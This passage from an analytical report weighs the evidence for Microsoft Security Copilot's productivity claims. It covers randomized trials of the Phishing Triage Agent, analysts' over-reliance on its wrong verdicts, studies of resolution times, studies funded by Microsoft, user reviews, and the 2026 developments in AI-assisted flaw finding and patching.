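The 6.5 figure is also based on perfect accuracy, because the agent got all 93 emails right. In Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, about 80 percent of the emails it flagged were malicious (precision), and it flagged about 80 percent of the malicious emails (recall). With those numbers the gain falls to 5.0 times, or to 3.1 times if 20 percent of the emails are malicious. Five times as many is probably the fairest figure for a company with a mix of emails like Microsoft's, and it would still be a large improvement.

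The claim of 77 percent better verdicts warrants more caution. The figure is the increase in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.53 to 0.93. The analysts with the agent saw only correctly flagged emails, so they could not raise a false alarm and their precision was 100 percent by construction. The analysts without the agent also had a reason to raise false alarms. They earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so flagging an email raised their expected score whenever they thought it had more than a 20 percent chance of being malicious. More than half of the emails they flagged were harmless. With a less accurate agent, the improvement in F1 falls to 48 percent.

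Fewer false alarms help, but a SOC also needs to know how many attacks get through. If the agent flags 80 percent of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 percent of those, the team catches about 70 percent. Analysts without the agent caught 79 percent. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated a gap of 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because Bono had set out to test whether recall stayed within about 3 points of manual work, and a trial this size can't rule out a larger loss.

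### When the agent is wrong

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono had to invent some. Each queue contained one harmless email labeled "malicious" and one malicious email labeled "harmless", each with a plausible explanation for the verdict.

When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54 percent of analysts who saw the verdict agreed with it. But 48 percent of analysts without the agent also thought the email was malicious, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts do not accept the agent's warnings without checking them. They also spent longer on malicious emails, which supports that interpretation.

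Analysts using the agent were much less careful when it labeled an email safe. They missed 46 percent of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without the agent missed 17 percent of the same emails. Each person saw one such email, so these figures represent roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Microsoft had warned the analysts that about 5 percent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

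Bono concludes that there is little point in having people review emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. If 118 of 1,000 reported emails were malicious, an agent with 80 percent recall would wrongly clear about 24 of them. Analysts who could see its verdicts would catch about 13 of those 24, and analysts who could not see them would catch about 20. If the agent closed the emails itself, nobody would catch any. Catching them requires reading nearly 900 more emails, so letting the agent close them may be sensible for a busy team. But the result is at least as good an argument for having analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdicts.

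In this example, the agent would close about 88 percent of the reports, and about one in 37 of those it closed would be a real attack. Johnson's automation claim doesn't include this kind of error figure.

### From a two-hour test to daily work

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that Security Copilot caused the gains on these tasks. It is much less clear that the same gains would appear in a working SOC. Microsoft chose the tasks, mostly to match features of its product, and participants did them once, in sessions of roughly two hours or less. In the analyst trials, Defender had already found the attacks, so the results can't show whether the tool would "catch what others miss".

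The researchers concede much of this. Edelman and colleagues write that real tasks will not match the tool's abilities so closely, and ask whether the tool is as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out". In the payroll case, somebody has to think of checking for a rule that forwards the clerk's mail before any software can summarize that rule. Cambon, Hecht and colleagues (2023) cover the beginners' trial and seven other studies in a Microsoft report, *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts*. They say they picked tasks likely to suit AI and expect the overall increase in speed to be "much lower". Bono and colleagues write that the freelancers in the sign-in rules trial may differ from in-house staff, and that the trial did not measure long-term learning or overreliance on the agent.

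Studies of GitHub Copilot suggest how much smaller a tool's gains can be in everyday work than in a laboratory test. Sida Peng, who also worked on the first two Security Copilot trials, led a trial in which Upwork developers wrote a small web server in 56 percent less time with the tool, a rate that would more than double their hourly output. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this result with field experiments in which developers using the same tool completed about 13 to 22 percent more code submissions per week at Microsoft, and 8 to 9 percent more at Accenture. Those estimates are imprecise, and programmers spend only part of their week writing code. But security analysts also have meetings, handovers and unusual cases that no test includes, so a similar drop would not be surprising.

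### Who ran the trials

Microsoft employees ran all five trials and wrote the papers. None names an outside funder, so Microsoft presumably paid for the work. The company was open about its role at first, crediting its Office of the Chief Economist in announcements in November 2023 and March 2024. A Microsoft research page lists the first trial among work meant to "measure and improve" the effects of its Copilot products on productivity.

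In March 2026, however, Microsoft (2026) cited "independent randomized controlled studies" of the Phishing Triage Agent, and its results included the 77 percent and 6.5 times figures from Bono's paper. Bono is the paper's only author and lists Microsoft as the affiliation. The study was therefore not independent, although the analysts who took part came from outside the company.

The same post says analysts triaged alerts "up to 78% faster", a figure that is not in the paper. Over the full queue, analysts with the agent were 11 percent faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. The post also says they "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails", but omits the words "per analyst minute". Analysts without the agent found 79 percent of the malicious emails, so those with it could not have found 6.5 times more in the same set.

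Bias in the papers is harder to show. They report the slower response task and the missed phishing emails, which a pure sales document would have left out. The choice of tasks is a larger risk, which an outside team could test by choosing its own. No such trial of Security Copilot has come to light. The closest outside work is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), for which researchers spent about fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts were students. They built their own AI assistant and studied how analysts used it on live cases. This was far more realistic than a two-hour test, but the researchers studied a different tool and did not assign it at random.

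## What live use and outside observers show

The best evidence from working security teams comes from Microsoft employees who analyzed customers' records. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) found that by the third month, organizations using Security Copilot resolved incidents in about 30 percent less time than a comparison group. The study was observational and customers chose whether to adopt the tool, so other differences between them may explain the result.

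### Resolution times at 177 organizations

The researchers used Defender's records from March 3 to August 30, 2024. They identified 89 organizations that had adopted Security Copilot and run it at least 200 times, then matched each with a customer that had not adopted it but seemed about equally likely to. The matching accounted for industry, country and the number of licenses for each security product. Two adopters shared a match, so the comparison group had 88 organizations. Together, the two groups resolved 95,522 incidents.

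The study compared how much each group's times changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups typically take 100 minutes at first. Attacks then get harder, and the comparison group slows to 120 minutes while the adopters speed up to 84. The estimated reduction is 30 percent, because 84 is 30 percent below 120, although the adopters' own times fell by only 16 percent.

In the first month after adoption, the adopters were 3 percent slower than expected from the comparison group's trend, and in the second they were 13 percent faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. From the third month, the reduction in time was 30.13 percent, with a p-value of 0.0487. Bono and colleagues suggest that organizations needed time to learn how to use the tool, which is plausible.

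The estimate is very imprecise. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 percent to about 51 percent. When the researchers changed their assumptions in five ways, the estimates stayed between 23 and 32 percent, but only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05. The weakest result came from including the very short incidents that the main analysis left out.

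Bono and colleagues do not claim that Security Copilot caused the improvement. A security team with a bigger budget might buy the tool, hire analysts and pay for training in the same month, and Defender's records would show only that incidents closed faster. The researchers also think the customers with the most to gain were probably the ones willing to pay, so other organizations should expect a smaller improvement. Microsoft is less careful in its marketing material, which describes teams using the tool as "demonstrating a 30% reduction".

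Even if the tool caused the whole 30 percent reduction, it would shorten only part of a defender's delay. The study timed each incident from when an analyst opened it, which left out the time that alerts spent in the queue. Timing ended when somebody marked the incident as resolved, whether or not the verdict was right. An analyst who took five minutes to wrongly dismiss the Denver payroll clerk's 3:10 a.m. sign-in would have lowered the average time.

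A 30 percent cut in the time analysts spend resolving incidents would still be worthwhile. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate from Vectra AI, a security company, that analysts spend 2.7 hours a day on this work, so the cut would save each of them about 49 minutes a day.

### How often guided response was right

Guided response, the feature that suggests a verdict on an incident and steps to contain it, uses random forests rather than a language model. Random forests are an older machine-learning method that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) explains how Microsoft built the feature and how often its suggestions matched the judgments of customers' analysts.

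The system retrains each week on incidents that analysts have graded as real threats, false alarms or "benign positives", a loosely defined category for informational incidents. Its inputs include the organization, the rule that raised each alert and the alert's severity. Every 15 minutes, it grades new incidents and looks for up to five similar ones from the same organization's last 180 days. It may also suggest containing a user account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine. It shows a grade or an action only when its confidence is high enough that about 90 percent of such suggestions should be correct.

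If the payroll clerk's colleagues often use a service that routes their traffic through other countries, and analysts have dismissed dozens of the resulting alerts, the system would probably lean toward dismissing the 3:10 a.m. alert too. This would usually save time, but a system that learns from analysts' past decisions can also learn their mistakes.

The paper's headline figures for triage, 87 percent precision and 41 percent recall, come from two different settings. In tests on past incidents, the models averaged 87 percent precision and 86 percent recall across the three grades. In live use, with a stricter confidence threshold, they suggested a grade for only 41 percent of incidents.

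The worst mistake is to grade a real threat as harmless. In a test on 9,160 incidents from one region, the model graded 220 of the 1,149 real threats, or 19 percent, as false alarms or benign. Freitas and Gharib call this mistake rare, at 2.4 percent, which is its share of all the incidents tested. The stricter threshold in live use should hold back some of these errors, and some of the analysts' grades used as the answer key may have been wrong. Still, 19 percent is close to the share of malicious emails that the Phishing Triage Agent missed in Microsoft's internal measurements.

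For containment actions, precision was 99 percent and coverage 62 percent. The models learned only from alerts on which an analyst had acted, so the 99 percent means that they usually picked the same action as the analyst, but it is weak evidence that any action was needed. The choice was also fairly easy, since 86 percent of the recorded actions in the busiest region were to contain an account.

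Customers responded positively to 89 percent of the recommendations that they confirmed or dismissed. However, the system works only on alerts from existing detectors, so it cannot find an attack that they all missed and is not evidence for the promise to "catch what others miss". Freitas and Gharib also wrote that full automation is often impractical because it requires confidence of around 99 percent, since a wrong action could disable a critical system. Johnson said the following year that the technology to automate 90 or 95 percent of the work already existed.

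### Customers' estimates and figures Microsoft paid for

Most of the other figures from live use are estimates by people who had chosen the product. Microsoft surveyed customers in its private preview in October 2023 and reported savings of "up to 40 percent" of analysts' time on investigation, threat hunting and similar tasks, and 60 percent or more on reports and minor troubleshooting. Microsoft's post doesn't give an average or the number of customers surveyed. Such estimates were far too high in the beginners' trial.

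Microsoft said the tool helped its Defender Experts, who investigate attacks for paying customers, write up incidents "90% faster", but did not say how it measured this. If this means they worked at 1.9 times their old speed, the time per write-up fell by 47 percent, almost the same as the 46 percent saving on summaries in the professionals' trial. If it means 90 percent less time, an hour's work took six minutes, and that claim would need much better evidence.

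In March 2026, Microsoft reported that the Phishing Triage Agent was saving analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. The saving is plausible because, at three minutes per email, it would mean 4,000 reported emails a month, a believable number for a large hospital network. *Microsoft Security Copilot Agents* (2025), a practitioner's column in Virtualization Review, also describes reported emails as a well-known drain on time, with more than 90 percent of them harmless or spam. Microsoft's post does not give the number of malicious emails the agent closed by mistake.

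Microsoft also paid the consulting arm of Forrester, a research company, to estimate the product's financial return. *The Projected Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft Security Copilot* (Forrester, 2024) projected a return of 99 to 348 percent over three years for a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees and a security team of 20. The consultants surveyed 307 decision-makers and interviewed four customers whose names Microsoft supplied. Forrester kept editorial control and advises readers to substitute their own estimates.

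The largest benefit in the projection is fewer breaches. Forrester assumed the company had a 69 percent chance of at least one breach a year, at a cost of $3.2 million, and that Security Copilot reduced the risk by 17.4 percent from the second year. Multiplying these gives about $384,000 a year. The 17.4 percent is the average reported by survey respondents only months after the product went on general sale. An organization that expects roughly one breach a year could not have noticed a reduction of that size so soon. Without this benefit, the low scenario goes from a 99 percent return to a loss of about 9 percent.

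The same survey gave an average reduction of 12.3 percent in mean time to respond, well below the 30 percent in the study of Defender records. The measures differ, but customers' own estimates are not always higher. The report's anecdotes are more dramatic. An insurance company's security chief, with a team of four, said that threat hunts had gone from perhaps 400 in a good month to 4,486, but did not say how many attacks the extra hunts found.

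Forrester published another study for Microsoft in May 2026. Its detailed account of Security Copilot is based on only two interviews, again with customers Microsoft had named. A manager at a government organization told Forrester that triage took at least 30 percent less time and that a team of nine had avoided two hires. A professional services firm reported cutting response time by 60 to 70 percent. The study's headline return of 124 percent is for Microsoft's whole range of security products.

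### A small test from outside Microsoft

Yusifbayli, a master's student in Tallinn, tested Security Copilot without Microsoft's involvement. *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis* (Yusifbayli, 2025) describes a simulated SOC in which nine analysts investigated incidents by hand and then with Security Copilot. The 42 manual investigations took 1,140 minutes in total, and the 42 assisted ones took 469. The average fell from 27 minutes to 11, or 59 percent.

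This is more than double the saving in Microsoft's trial with professionals, but the study's design was weaker. The analysts used the tool in the second round, on the same or similar incidents, so practice probably explains part of the gain. Yusifbayli knew the correct answer for every incident but reported accuracy only through the analysts' opinions. The analysts rated the tool 4.2 out of 5 for helping them classify incidents.

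Their comments were mixed. One expected Security Copilot to become every analyst's "future friend", while another thought experienced analysts still did better. Four of the nine used other AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to help write their questions. Yusifbayli also found that Security Copilot gave generic answers when an alert lacked details such as the process involved, so its usefulness depends partly on Johnson's premise that defenders already have the data.

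### Early praise and the leaked recording

On the day Microsoft announced Security Copilot in 2023, a Forrester analyst welcomed it as the first legitimate AI for security operations. *Generative AI Goes Mainstream In Security With Microsoft Security Copilot* argued that earlier AI had mostly improved detection, while this product could help people investigate and respond. The analyst was judging the product's potential, since customers could not yet buy it.

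The analyst warned that an intruder who got into the tool could learn a lot about the organization, that customers would become more dependent on Microsoft, and that poor logging would limit what the tool could do. In Microsoft's demonstration, one answer referred to Windows 9, which never existed. Forrester predicted that use would "plummet" after the novelty wore off unless the tool made staff faster or better.

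Business Insider later obtained audio of an internal Microsoft presentation about early tests in which GPT-4 looked for signs of an attack in a Windows security log. According to Futurism, the researcher Lloyd Greenwald said the team "had to cherry-pick a little bit to get an example that looked good". The model sometimes strayed from the question, and it gave different answers when the team repeated a question. Greenwald also said of another set of questions that "this is just what we demoed to the government".

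Microsoft replied that this was exploratory work that predated Security Copilot and used simulations built from public data. The recording partly supports this, because Greenwald explained that the model had no access to real data to ground its answers, whereas the finished product does. The leak is therefore a good reason to distrust early demonstrations but weak evidence about the product customers bought. The later trials are much better evidence about that product, although they did not test whether it gives the same answer twice.

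### Users' and analysts' verdicts, 2025 and 2026

The most common complaint in recent reviews is cost. In PeerSpot's *User Reviews of Microsoft Security Copilot*, updated in October 2025, Hiram Machado, chief executive of adaQuest, called the tool too expensive for many customers. adaQuest turns it on to get an action plan or investigate a particular incident, then turns it off. Customers who use it this way get little of the continuous help that Microsoft advertises. Wes Miller of Directions on Microsoft takes a similar view in *Security Copilot* (2024, updated July 2026), a report subtitled "Expanding and Expensive". Miller says that the tool can speed up experienced analysts and help new ones learn, but that heavy use costs a lot and agents typically add to the bill. The units now included with Microsoft 365 E5 should ease this problem for customers who stay within their allowance.

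Opinions on accuracy are mildly favorable. A SOC analyst on PeerSpot estimated that the tool saved 30 to 50 percent of analysts' time but had reservations about complex cases. Another reviewer there praised the faster response times but worried about reliability. A September 2025 TrustRadius review, *Microsoft Copilot for Security Worth it*, recommended the tool for its close connection to Sentinel but warned that setup was complex and that the tool sometimes made things up. People choose whether to post reviews, so these reviews show which problems users run into but not how common those problems are.

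Several of these users valued the tool mainly because they already had Microsoft's other security products. Yusifbayli chose it partly because it worked smoothly with Defender and Sentinel, and noted that rival assistants also depend heavily on their makers' own data. There is much less evidence for organizations that mostly use other vendors' products, because Microsoft's study of live use counted only incidents in Defender.

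In 2026, Microsoft announced that the analyst firm KuppingerCole had named it "an overall leader" in a report on AI for security operations centers. That is a favorable outside opinion of Microsoft's market position, but it does not measure how much time Security Copilot saves.

### Attackers and defenders by late 2026

When it announced that ranking, Microsoft said attack techniques were becoming faster and more complex, and that a security operations center's effectiveness now depends less on collecting more data. This is close to Johnson's view that the hard part is reasoning over the data quickly. But much of the year's news about AI and security was about software flaws, which defenders have to fix before attackers exploit them.

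In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June. Across about fifteen benchmarks, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also judged it a step up from earlier models. Only one of the benchmarks Epoch AI used was specifically about defense, so the results mainly measure what attackers could gain.

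The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Disclosures of serious flaws at 21 notable organizations in May were 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and Epoch AI noted that older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a heavily checked free software project, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. It more clearly helped defenders by raising fewer false alarms overall and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

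Defenders can use such a model to find flaws before attackers do, but a flaw remains dangerous until they install the patch. By November, the number of patches had itself become a problem. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that, by the security firm Qualys's count, Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, a company that sells automated attack testing, said organizations were installing emergency patches within hours, often without full testing.

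Some of those patches broke things. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked an outage at the National Security Agency to fixes for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Microsoft said that its own outage that month had nothing to do with AI, and the government saw no sign that the month's outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

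Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official and now a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told The Straits Times that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders, because companies can find ten times as many flaws. She may well be right about finding flaws. Of the 100,000 disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, so defenders could do much of the most urgent work by fixing a small fraction first. But neither number measures whether break-ins rose or fell, and finding ten times as many flaws helps less if organizations cannot safely install the fixes. By late 2026, AI had clearly helped defenders find more flaws, but it is uncertain whether they were safer overall.

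Faster alert triage, the original purpose of Security Copilot, does little to help a bank with a backlog of patches. Microsoft's Vulnerability Remediation Agent, which looks for newly discovered flaws on an organization's devices, is closer to what such a bank needs. The technology chief of a renewable energy company told Microsoft that the agent had cut a two-week process to two minutes. That may be enough time to find and rank the flaws, but hardly enough to test the patches.
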